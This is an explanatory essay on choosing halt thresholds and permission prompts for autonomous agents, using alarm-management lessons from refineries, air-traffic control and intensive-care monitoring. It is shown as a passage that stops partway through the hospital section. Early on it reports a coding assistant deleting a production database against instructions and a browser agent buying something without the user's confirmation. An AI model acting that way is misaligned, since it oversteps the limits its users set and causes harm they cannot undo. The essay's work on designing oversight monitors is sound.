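# Setting halt thresholds for autonomous agents with lessons from industrial and clinical alarm management

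## Halts, alarms and the two ways a threshold can be wrong

A halt threshold is the level of a measurement or risk score at which an autonomous agent stops. The agent may be a machine, such as a warehouse robot or a self-driving car, or a program that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing a series of commands. Because no person approves each step, the agent's designers must decide in advance which signs of trouble will stop it. Chemical plants, hospitals and air-traffic control centres faced much the same problem with their alarms decades earlier, and a good deal of what researchers know about thresholds comes from those settings.

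When a carton-packing robot arm's wrist sensor reads a higher force than usual, the arm may be pressing on a stiff box or on somebody's hand. Similarly, when a developer tells a coding agent (a language model that writes software and runs commands) to tidy up a project and its next command will delete a database, that database may hold old test data or the company's customer records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. It also reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

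In both examples the same reading fits two very different situations, so any rule will sometimes be wrong. A halt here means any interruption of the agent's action, whether a full stop, a pause to ask a person, or a blocked step. A false stop is a halt when no hazard was present. A missed hazard is a real hazard that triggered no halt, or triggered one too late to help, as when a robot arm stops only after it has broken a finger.

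### What crossing the threshold sets off

Designers also choose what happens at the threshold, and the options differ most in what follows if nobody reacts. With a warning, the agent carries on, as when a robot arm keeps pressing while a light flashes. With a permission request, the agent waits, and a deletion goes ahead only if the developer approves it. With an automatic stop, the controller cuts the motors or the software blocks the command without anyone having to act. A warning alone is not a halt, and engineers call its errors false alarms rather than false stops.

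The process industries choose between a warning and an automatic stop mainly by whether the operator has time to respond. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a guide to the alarm standard ISA-18.2, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a response from the operator. A signal of an abnormal condition that needs no action is an alert, and a request for action during normal running is a prompt. The guide then compares the time left before the harm occurs with the time the operator needs to confirm the alarm and correct the fault. If there is too little time, the plant should have an interlock, which responds automatically, instead of an alarm. The guide's sample priority grid marks a severe consequence with under five minutes to act as invalid rather than highest priority, and the engineers have to redesign the alarm.

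By that standard, the arm pressing on a hand needs an automatic stop, because nobody can read a warning and reach a button in time. But the deletion command does no damage until it runs, so the agent can ask for permission and the developer can take as long as they like to decide.

### Why moving the threshold only trades errors

A monitor can give every action a risk score and halt those that score above a threshold. Dangerous actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some harmless actions look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. The false-stop rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor halts, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

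Lowering the halt threshold makes the monitor miss fewer hazards but halt more harmless work, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better information, so that the monitor's scores for hazardous and harmless actions overlap less. Examples are a camera that shows whether there is a hand under the gripper, or a lookup of whether the database is live. In signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that describes such problems, the distance between the two sets of scores is the detector's sensitivity, and the position of the threshold is a separate choice.

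Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hazards and halts 1% of harmless actions. If its scores for hazards and for harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, the means of the two curves are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold to catch 99% of hazards would also halt 10% of harmless actions. To catch 99% and still halt only 1%, the designer needs a better monitor, one that separates the means by about 4.7 standard deviations.

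### Rare hazards and low precision

The person who has to deal with a halt wants to know how likely it is to be justified. The share of halts that are justified is called the precision. It depends on the base rate, meaning how often hazards occur, so it cannot be worked out from the false-stop rate alone, even one as low as 1%.

Let the agent take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of the 10, which makes 9 justified halts. It also halts 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which makes about 100 false stops. So 9 halts in 109 are justified, a precision of about 8%. In general, with base rate b, hit rate H (one minus the miss rate) and false-stop rate F:

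precision = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Making an agent safer therefore lowers the monitor's precision if its settings stay the same. If the agent becomes ten times safer, so that only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, precision falls below 1%.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that collisions are so rare that the probability of a real one after a warning can be quite low, even when the detector has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the same point about automated detectors generally, including very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named false alarms as a common reason people stop using automation. They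 attributed these alarms to designers, who often set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions without considering the base rate.

Air-traffic control computers warn controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these conflict alerts at American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. In an extreme case, a control system for West African upper airspace generated 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, and the experts who reviewed them for *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) classed 313 as false.

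### A cost rule for the threshold

Is a precision of 8% too low? That depends on what the errors cost. Write C_false for the cost of a false stop and C_miss for the cost of a missed hazard, and let p be the probability that the action in front of the monitor is dangerous. Halting it costs C_false if it was harmless, so the expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C_false. Letting it run costs C_miss if it was dangerous, so the expected cost of continuing is p × C_miss. Halting is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranged, the rule is to halt when

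p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed hazard does 50 times as much harm as a false stop, the threshold is a hazard probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The designer should therefore stop the agent even for actions that are 98% likely to be fine. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Deleting a database does more harm than misnaming a file, so one agent may need different thresholds for different commands.

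The example monitor's line is too far to the left. The 2% rule applies to the marginal action, the one that only just crosses the line, and with the bell curves above, that action has a hazard probability of about 0.7%. The 8% is an average over everything the monitor halts, including some flagrant cases, so comparing it with the 2% doesn't show whether the line is in the right place. The table gives the results per 10,000 actions at several settings, with losses in units of one false stop.

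| Setting | Hazards caught | False stops | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 of 10 | 0 | – | 500 |
| Very sensitive (99% caught, 10% false stops) | 9.9 | 999 | 1% | 1,004 |
| The example (90%, 1%) | 9 | 100 | 8% | 150 |
| Line at p = 2% (83%, 0.4%) | 8.3 | 42 | 17% | 125 |
| Very strict (50%, 0.015%) | 5 | 1.5 | 76% | 252 |
| Better information (99%, 1%) | 9.9 | 100 | 9% | 105 |

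The most sensitive setting leads to twice the total loss of having no monitor, so a monitor does net harm once its false-stop rate passes a break-even point. The setting with the highest precision doesn't minimize loss either, because although it rarely halts an agent without good reason, it misses half the hazards.

The rule needs a real probability, and a risk score is not automatically one. Rabanser and colleagues separate two relevant properties, though they apply them to an agent's confidence that it will complete a task. Calibration means that confidence matches the success rate, so 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence should succeed. Discrimination means that successes get higher numbers than failures, which corresponds to the distance between the humps. A monitor can have good discrimination but poor calibration. If it gives a risk of 2% when the real risk is 10%, as might happen,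 a designer who trusts that number will set the threshold in the wrong place.

The rule also makes three assumptions. The first is that a halt always averts the harm. If a halt works only half the time, it avoids only half of C_miss, and the threshold in the example rises from 2% to about 4%. If stopping can itself cause an accident, the calculation changes again. The second assumption is that somebody knows the costs, which is more plausible for a ruined carton than for a lost finger or a leaked customer list. The third, which psychologists have tested for decades, is that people respond in the same way however often the system interrupts them.

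### Do people stop listening?

Repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real one, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Hospital staff know a version of this problem as alarm fatigue. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, announced its approach in stages (Warning A, then B, then C), and tracked both their fear and whether they protected themselves. In the basic procedure they had three minutes to act, but most of those who protected themselves did so immediately, at the onset of Warning A. If people decide at the first signal, earlier false alarms will already have influenced them before a second arrives, so adding a louder warning later may do little to repair a distrusted one.

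Later experiments measured how precise an alarm has to be. Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowly when only 25% were. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, covered a wider range in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. While they worked out supply orders in their heads, they also had to decide whether to send containers back for rework when a red light came on. The alarm caught 80% of bad containers and flagged 40% of good ones throughout, so the researchers could vary its precision from 10% to 90% by changing only the share of bad containers.

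When the students had no way to check an alarm, they responded to nearly all of them at a precision of 70% or 90%. At a precision of 10%, they responded to about 16% in the second half of the session. Individual students differed widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 3 obeyed practically all of them, and the other 16 responded to only some. If a person responded to 16% of the alarms in the example above, where precision is 8%, they would act on one or two of the nine hazards the monitor flagged.

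The students who ignored the alarms were probably not being careless. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so the two errors were equally bad and the cost rule puts the threshold for acting at 50%. Under those incentives, they were right to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong. Doing so also left them more attention for the arithmetic, and students with less precise alarms did somewhat better at it. This makes the cry-wolf effect harder to train away. A developer who loses a minute to each needless interruption, and who would not personally pay for the lost database, has a different cost ratio from the company's and may be acting sensibly on it.

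The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests a remedy. Participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, though this took time from another task, and they became much less likely to ignore alarms. The improvement persisted in the third experiment, where checking was more laborious, but a further task competing for attention affected it in the fourth.

### False alarms against misses

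If false alarms do this kind of damage, a designer might prefer a system that errs by missing problems. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms and misses directly. It distinguished compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, not intervening when it is silent. The obvious theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

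Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told both groups with faulty alarms which kind of error to expect.

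| Alarm | Time to respond to a true alarm | Detection of failures (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The students with the false-alarm-prone system detected failures less well than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they were not ignoring it, but the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first. More surprisingly, they also steered worse while the alarm was silent than students with a perfect alarm did. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge during silence, but they seem to have watched it anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so conspicuous that it damages trust in the whole system, while a miss may go unnoticed. They also allow that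 the number of interruptions could explain the result.

This is decent evidence that false alarms do harm beyond the time they take, but not that misses are less harmful, because in this experiment a student who missed a failure lost only a bonus. Each group had only about eight students, and failures occurred on half the trials, a rate no working plant would tolerate. The effect on the second task is also unsettled. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a cockpit traffic alert and found that compliance fell as false alerts increased, as expected, but that their simulated flying improved. Perhaps those pilots ignored the alert, while Dixon's students kept checking.

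### The controllers who did not tune out

The best evidence against a universal cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks surrounding 495 real conflict alerts at American control centres. They classified each alert as true or false and checked the tracks for a change of course in response. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates were no more likely to ignore true alerts and no slower to respond to them. They left more alerts unanswered overall, but the researchers found no sign that the neglected ones were true. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), with 497 alerts from five facilities, reached the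 same conclusion.

The tracks also showed that this was because controllers were watching the traffic themselves and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The alert was a second check on something they already knew about. This fits the chemical-plant experiments, in which the cry-wolf effect shrank once people could check alarms for themselves. A user who has been reading along with a coding agent is in a position much like the controller's, while a user who returns from a break to a request about an unfamiliar file is closer to the student with the red light.

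Wickens and colleagues showed that skilled people with their own view of the situation can tolerate alerts that are wrong about half the time. In their study, 45% of alerts were false, so precision was 55%, and it was 42% at the worst centre. Both figures are above the level at which Getty's participants slowed down, and far above the 8% in the worked example. The study is therefore not evidence that skilled people could tolerate alerts that are wrong eleven times in twelve.

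So the third assumption fails in some conditions and holds in others, and the cost rule can account for this. A false warning that makes people slower to believe the next one should count for more than the interruption, because it also makes a future missed hazard more likely. Suppose every twenty false warnings lead to one hazard that somebody later ignores. At 50 to 1, each false warning then counts as 1 for the interruption and 2.5 for the lost trust, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 6.5%. The figure of one in twenty is invented, and no general value exists to replace it, because response dropped when precision fell below 39% in one laboratory and below 70% in another. A designer would have to measure it with the people who will receive the warnings.

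This correction doesn't affect an automatic stop that nobody can switch off. It does affect permission requests, which may fail differently from the alarms in these experiments. Someone tired of a warning light can ignore it and nothing happens, but an agent waiting for permission sits idle until someone answers. People tired of its requests may therefore approve them just to get it moving again.

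## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and alarm rationalization

Air-traffic controllers could tolerate false conflict alerts because they had been watching the traffic and already mostly knew what was happening. But on 24 July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had to work out what was happening from their alarms.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. During a thunderstorm that morning, lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Operators shut down most of the connected plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol. A valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's vessels had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing in until it filled the vessel and passed through the pressure-relief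 system towards the flare, where a refinery burns off surplus gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped and exploded, some five hours after the storm first upset the plant. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) reports that 26 people were injured and repairs cost $100 million.

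*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang et al., 2016) reports that the operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If the two operators had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond. The priorities didn't help them choose, because the refinery's engineers had marked 87% of the configured alarms as high priority. According to Adnan, the operators never recognized that the valve was stuck.

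HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making safety-critical alarms, including those on flare systems, easy to tell from the rest. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm. Other recommendations covered displays that show the state of the whole process, training for long upsets, and checks on changes to the plant. Alarm overload was therefore one of several causes. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, though the valve would still have been stuck.

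### From one refinery to three standards

Milford Haven's alarm system was fairly typical. Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed 15 plants for the HSE, and Wang and colleagues summarize the results. The plants averaged between 2 and 33 alarms every ten minutes in normal running and peaked at between 72 and 625 during upsets. Milford Haven's rate just before the explosion works out at about 257 per ten minutes, well inside the range for upsets.

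Alarms had multiplied because computers made them easy to add. When each alarm needed its own hardware, the designers of a process unit would choose perhaps 30 to 50 and justify each one. On a computer, an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit, and it is easy to believe that more alarms make a plant safer. One plant had 150 alarms in its hard-wired system and 14,000 in the computerized one. Another estimate, also in Wang and colleagues' review, is that the number of alarms per operator grew from under 100 in 1960 to about 4,000 in 2000. A developer who can add a permission prompt to a coding agent with one line in a settings file faces the same temptation to add more.

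EEMUA, an association for companies that own or run industrial plants, published a guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with the standard ISA-18.2, which covers alarms from proposal to removal. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted that text into an international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014.

The guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2024), which adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The international standard is in its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), which makes only minor technical changes. ISA last revised the American standard as *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) and was starting on a third edition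 at the end of 2022. The American National Standards Institute's online store now labels the 2016 text historical, so engineers should check for a successor before buying it.

### Reviewing an alarm

Rationalization is the review in which a team decides whether each alarm should exist and how to set it. Before it begins, the site writes an alarm philosophy, which gives all the reviewers the same rules for what counts as an alarm, how to assign priorities and who may change a setting. Without such rules, each engineer may rate their own equipment's alarms as high priority, and the plant could easily end up with something like 87% of its alarms in that category.

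The team then lists the candidate alarms, including every alarm already installed, and reviews them one at a time. For each, the team asks what could cause the alarm, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has to do it. A candidate fails if nobody on the team can name an action for the operator to take.

Wang and colleagues describe several alarms at a 300-megawatt power unit in Shandong, China, that would fail rationalization. One sounded whenever a control loop went from automatic to manual, although operators had often switched it themselves. The main steam temperature had three sensors, each with its own high and low alarm, although one high and one low alarm based on all three readings would have been enough.

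An alarm that passes gets a written entry. The one below is for an invented petrol tank that overflows at 12 metres.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | High level, Tank 7 |
| Likely causes | Delivery larger than planned; outlet valve shut by mistake; faulty gauge |
| If nobody acts | An automatic shutoff at 11.6 m interrupts the delivery; if that fails, petrol overflows and may ignite |
| Operator's response | Compare the level with the delivery flow, divert the delivery to Tank 8, confirm that the level stops rising |
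| Time the response takes | 15 minutes |
| Time available | 30 minutes until the shutoff |
| Priority | Medium |
| Setpoint | 11.0 m |
| Deadband and delay | Clears at 10.9 m; level must stay above 11.0 m for 30 seconds before the alarm sounds |
| Testing | Check the gauge by hand every month; test the alarm every year |
| Record | Reviewers, date, reasons for each choice |

The team works backwards from the shutoff level to find the alarm setpoint. At the fastest filling rate, the level rises 2 centimetres a minute, or 30 centimetres in the 15 minutes the operator needs to respond. The team doubles that distance in case the operator is busy, and puts the alarm 60 centimetres below the shutoff. If the pump filled the tank ten times as fast, the level would rise those 60 centimetres in three minutes, too quickly for the operator to respond. The team would then have to set the alarm much lower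 or rely on the shutoff alone, as plants do with trips, which are automatic shutdowns that need no operator action.

This way of choosing a threshold differs from the cost rule. The tank's alarm must sound early enough to be useful, which puts an upper limit on its setpoint. Above that limit, the alarm would come too late for every real hazard, so each one would count as missed. The cost rule can only help choose among the settings below the limit.

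Priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it arrives. If the team assumes that the shutoff works, "medium" is reasonable here, because ignoring the alarm would likely only interrupt a delivery. If the team doesn't count on the shutoff, the result is a petrol spill and the priority should be high. Either convention is defensible, but the alarm philosophy must specify one so that different teams rate identical tanks the same way.

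Finally, the site deletes the rejected alarms, loads the approved settings and puts later changes through a formal review, known as management of change. Without this review, an operator who finds the 11.0-metre alarm annoying could move it to 11.5 metres during a night shift. The alarm would sound less often, but it would leave five minutes for a response that takes fifteen.

### Kinds of nuisance alarm

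A nuisance alarm is one that needs no response, or sounds needlessly or too often. The worst are usually chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly within a short time. Hexagon's *Fixing your nuisance alarms just got a lot easier*, a software vendor's guide, gives three or more times in a minute as a popular cutoff. A fleeting alarm also clears within seconds but does not immediately return.

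Chattering may account for 10% to 60% of all alarms, according to one source that Wang and colleagues cite, but the average was above 70% in an analysis of 75 alarm systems. ISA mentions reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms in a day. At the Shandong power unit, an alarm sounded if the gap between the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors in the generator exceeded 8 degrees. The gap stayed close to that limit, and sensor noise pushed the reading across it 105 times in an hour. None of those alarms lasted longer than two seconds.

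Repeating alarms come back over a longer period. Bransby and Jenkinson found one caused by a control loop that cycled on and off every 43 minutes. A stale alarm stays on for more than 24 hours and clutters the list where operators have to spot new ones.

Other nuisance alarms have a steady signal and a setpoint that looks sensible, but the setpoint does not adjust to conditions in the rest of the plant. At the power unit, a boiler's water level was falling, so the control system increased the flow from the feedwater pump. The high flow set off an alarm even though the pump was working properly. When the pump later shut down, its low-flow alarm sounded too. Wang and colleagues propose a limit that rises and falls with the current in the pump's motor, and a rule that turns off the low-flow alarm when the pump is off. The new limit could also detect a pump that drew too much current for its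 flow while staying within the old fixed limits.

### How many alarms are too many?

IEC expects a site to keep measuring its alarm system after the review. Plants commonly use the targets below, which come from EEMUA's guide and the two standards. The right-hand column shows how far real plants have missed them.

| Measure | Common target | A plant that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per operator | 1 to 2 alarms per ten minutes | 119 (Shandong, for the whole unit) |
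| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | 100% (Shandong) |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80/15/5 | 87% high (Milford Haven) |
| Chattering alarms | None | One that sounded 105 times in an hour (Shandong) |
| Alarms on for over 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | – |

The Shandong averages cover 31 days in March 2014, when the number of alarms in ten minutes ranged from 19 to 342. The average rate is for the whole unit rather than for each operator, but five operators sharing the alarms equally would still have had about 24 each. Wang and colleagues list other plants with similar trouble. A major Singapore refinery had about 11,000 alarms a day in abnormal operation, or 76 every ten minutes, and BP oil plants averaged between 17 and 60 every ten minutes. The problem was milder in a study of 29 Japanese chemical plants, where 15 exceeded EEMUA's benchmark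 and the worst had 7.5 alarms per operator.

The targets rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. The experiments in the previous section tested how people respond when alarms are often wrong, so they don't show how many correct alarms a person can handle. Emerson, which makes control systems, is surely right to argue that operators respond less accurately and less promptly as alarms become more frequent, but that doesn't show that the limit is two rather than four.

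Arithmetic supports the order of magnitude of these targets. If each alarm takes five minutes of an operator's attention, two alarms fill a ten-minute period and leave no time for running the plant. With ten alarms, the operator has a minute for each, which is perhaps enough to acknowledge the alarm and look at a trend, but not to find a stuck valve. An operator whose alarms take 30 seconds each could handle more. Exceeding the targets is therefore a reasonable sign that something is wrong, but the exact numbers are conventions, and a site should compare them with the response times in its own rationalization records. The 80/15/5 split is also a convention. It gives most alarms a low priority because a high priority helps an operator choose what to handle first only if few alarms have it.

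The ten-alarm limit is also the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Wang and colleagues note that no single definition exists, but in the most widely accepted one, a flood begins with ten or more alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The generator alarm that sounded 105 times in an hour averaged 17.5 every ten minutes, so it alone could cause a flood.

Most alarm floods include many nuisance alarms, but those that lead to accidents can consist largely of correct alarms, which are harder to remove. In January 2014 the steam pressure at the Shandong unit rose too high. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, realized their mistake and shut down two coal mills. The pressure then fell so sharply that the water level in the boiler surged and tripped the unit. Over 13 minutes, 80 different alarms came on.

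A team that reviewed those alarms one at a time would probably have kept most of them, because each would be useful if it came on alone. But one fault spreads through connected equipment and sets off many alarms, so plants also use rules that depend on the plant's state. Switching off a coal mill at Shandong always set off alarms for a lost flame and low air pressure in that mill, so the control system could hide them whenever an operator had switched the mill off on purpose. Hiding everything except the first alarm in a flood and treating that one as the cause can mislead operators, because, as Wang and colleagues warn, the first alarm may simply belong to the variable that changes fastest or has the tightest limit.

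### Deadbands

Engineers can stop much of the chattering without moving the setpoint by adding a deadband, a gap between the level that sets off an alarm and the level that clears it. The petrol tank's alarm sounds at 11.0 metres and clears at 10.9, so ripples a few centimetres high cannot switch it on and off.

Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, another vendor's guide, suggests starting with a deadband of about 5% for flow and level, 2% for pressure and 1% for temperature. It adds that almost every system has hundreds of sensors with the deadband set to zero. On a 12-metre tank, 5% is 60 centimetres, so the alarm would stay on long after the danger had passed. Where somebody has measured the ripples, their size is a better basis for setting the deadband.

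Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, treat an alarm with a deadband as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Let a be the probability that a reading is above the upper level, and c the probability that it is below the lower one. In the long run the alarm is on for this share of the time:

a / (a + c)

It is off for the remaining c / (a + c), and from there each reading has probability a of setting it off. New alarms therefore begin at a rate, per reading, of

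(a × c) / (a + c)

Suppose a temperature hovers exactly at its limit. Without a deadband, half the readings are above the limit and half below, so a and c are both 0.5 and the alarm sounds 250 times in 1,000 readings. A deadband wide enough that only 5% of readings fall below its lower edge cuts that to about 45, but the alarm is then on 91% of the time instead of 50%. A deadband merges many short alarms into a few long ones, but it cannot prevent the first one, even if that one is false.

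### Delay timers

A delay timer can prevent the first alarm by requiring several readings in a row above the limit before the alarm sounds. If each reading has probability p of exceeding the limit when nothing is wrong, and the readings are independent, the probability that n in a row exceed it is p^n. With p = 0.05 and n = 3, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.0125%. For a sensor read once a second, this reduces the time in false alarm from 4,320 seconds a day to about 11.

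The alarm for a real fault now comes later. Let q be the probability that a reading exceeds the limit during a fault, and let W(n) be the average number of readings before n in a row have done so. To complete a run of n, the readings must first complete a run of n − 1, which takes W(n − 1) on average, and then comes one more reading. With probability 1 − q that reading falls short, and the count starts again from zero. So

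W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × W(n)

which, starting from W(0) = 0, works out to

W(n) = (1 − q^n) / ((1 − q) × q^n)

If a fault pushes each reading over the limit with probability q = 0.9, requiring three consecutive readings instead of one raises the average wait from 1.1 readings to 3.7. The wait grows much more for a slight fault that exceeds the limit only half the time, from 2 readings to 14. At one reading a second, a 14-second wait matters little for a petrol tank filling at 2 centimetres a minute. But a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 17 metres in one second, which is the delay Uber built into its self-driving test car.

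If the alarm clears at the first normal reading, the timer also reduces the time the alarm is on during the obvious fault, from 90% to 73%. Engineers prevent this with an off-delay, which requires several normal readings in a row before the alarm clears.

Adnan and colleagues calculated what happens when the on-delay and off-delay are equal, using a simulated process whose readings average 0 in normal running and 2 during a fault. They set the threshold so that false alarms and misses were equally common. They counted a detection at the first faulty reading as zero delay, so their figures start about one reading lower than the formula's.

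| Readings required in a row | False-alarm rate and miss rate (each) | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 |

Using several readings reduces both false alarms and misses because they hold more information than one, but it delays the alarm. An earlier method by Izadi, Shah, Chen and others compared settings by their false alarms and misses. Adnan and colleagues built on it by adding delay as a third requirement. In their example, only the four-reading timer meets the designer's limits of 4% false alarms, 3% misses and an average delay of six readings.

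That answer is less certain than it looks, because the table's error rates match a fault whose readings have a standard deviation of 2, while its delays match a variance of 2, which is a narrower spread. If the wider spread is used throughout, the four-reading timer takes about seven readings on average, and no timer meets all three requirements. A designer who misjudges how noisy a fault will be could make the same mistake on a real plant.

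In the thesis, Adnan also studied a timer that sounds the alarm when, for example, three of the last four readings exceed the limit, so that one normal reading no longer resets the count. With p = 0.05, the false alarm rate for a given window of four is about 0.05%, roughly four times the rate for three in a row but still a hundredth of the original 5%. With q = 0.9, a window of four readings during a fault meets the condition 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a run of three.

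### When readings are not independent

All these gains assume that each reading is independent of the one before, which is seldom true in practice. A tank that is unusually full now will still be unusually full a second later, and *Delay-Timer Alarm Design for Uncertain Chemical Systems* notes that automatic control introduces strong correlations even where the process had none.

Suppose that 5% of normal readings exceed the limit, as before, but that each reading over the limit has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The probability of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%. The timer cuts the false rate by only about a third, because the second and third readings add little new information. If the readings were independent, it would cut the rate to 1/400 of its original value. Wang and colleagues point out that the formulas linking timer settings to error rates hold for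 independent readings of a single variable, and that nobody has a general replacement for more complicated cases.

A site with good records can work around this by checking how long its false alarms last. All 105 alarms from the generator's temperature sensors ended within two readings, so a timer that required three consecutive alarm readings would have removed them all, however correlated the readings were. A timer of a few seconds would probably not have helped with the loop that had a 43-minute cycle, and the solution was to fix the loop itself.

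### Fewer alarms and fewer accidents

Rationalization can shorten the list of configured alarms without reducing the operators' load. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Timms on industrial sites with more than 15,000 configured alarms, where the review removed over half of them. Deleting 8,000 alarms that never sounded would not reduce the number of interruptions. A three-second delay on the generator alarm would have prevented 105 interruptions in an hour.

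The alarm rate is a better measure of load, but it doesn't capture missed or late alarms. A plant can meet its target rate by moving setpoints closer to danger, lengthening delays or switching alarms off, but its operators will then learn of real faults later or not at all. The IEC standard has a separate clause on unauthorized suppression, evidently to address this risk.

Engineers who argue for better alarm systems cite accidents with missing alarms as well as accidents with too many. Adnan describes six accidents. Operators had too many alarms in two of them, at Milford Haven and at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In three others, the crucial alarm never sounded. At the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stopped registering the rising level, so its alarms stayed silent, and an independent high-level switch also failed. At BP's Texas City refinery in the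 same year, a level indicator showed a falling level in a tower that was overfilling, and 15 people died. At a Phillips plant in Texas in 1989, a valve was open while its control-room switch was set to closed, and there was no alarm to detect the mismatch. The sixth was the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, after which a national commission called for more automated alarms on drilling rigs.

The six accidents are not a fair sample, because an author picked them to make a case. But a review that aimed only to delete alarms would not have helped at Buncefield, Texas City or the Phillips plant. Proper rationalization starts from the hazards and can add a missing alarm or, as in the tank's entry, a schedule for testing the gauge.

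Few plant owners can tell whether a review has made their plant safer, because they would need to know how often operators responded correctly and in time to the alarms that required a response. Wang and colleagues note that the plant's database omits many operator actions, and that software has difficulty matching the recorded ones to particular alarms. A coding agent's developers are better placed to measure responses, because the agent's log can hold every command and the user's answer to every permission request.

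## Heart monitors in intensive care and the studies of alarm fatigue

Hospital researchers have measured whether each alarm was correct and how long staff took to respond, which plant databases mostly leave out. A patient in intensive care wears electrodes on the chest and usually an oxygen sensor on a finger. A bedside monitor compares the patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen with preset limits. In a case reported in the American press in 2010, a monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

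### A month of alarms at one hospital

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive-care units of the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The study included all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 1,154,201 concerned heart rhythm, 612,927 a measurement outside its limits, and 791,632 a technical problem such as a loose electrode.

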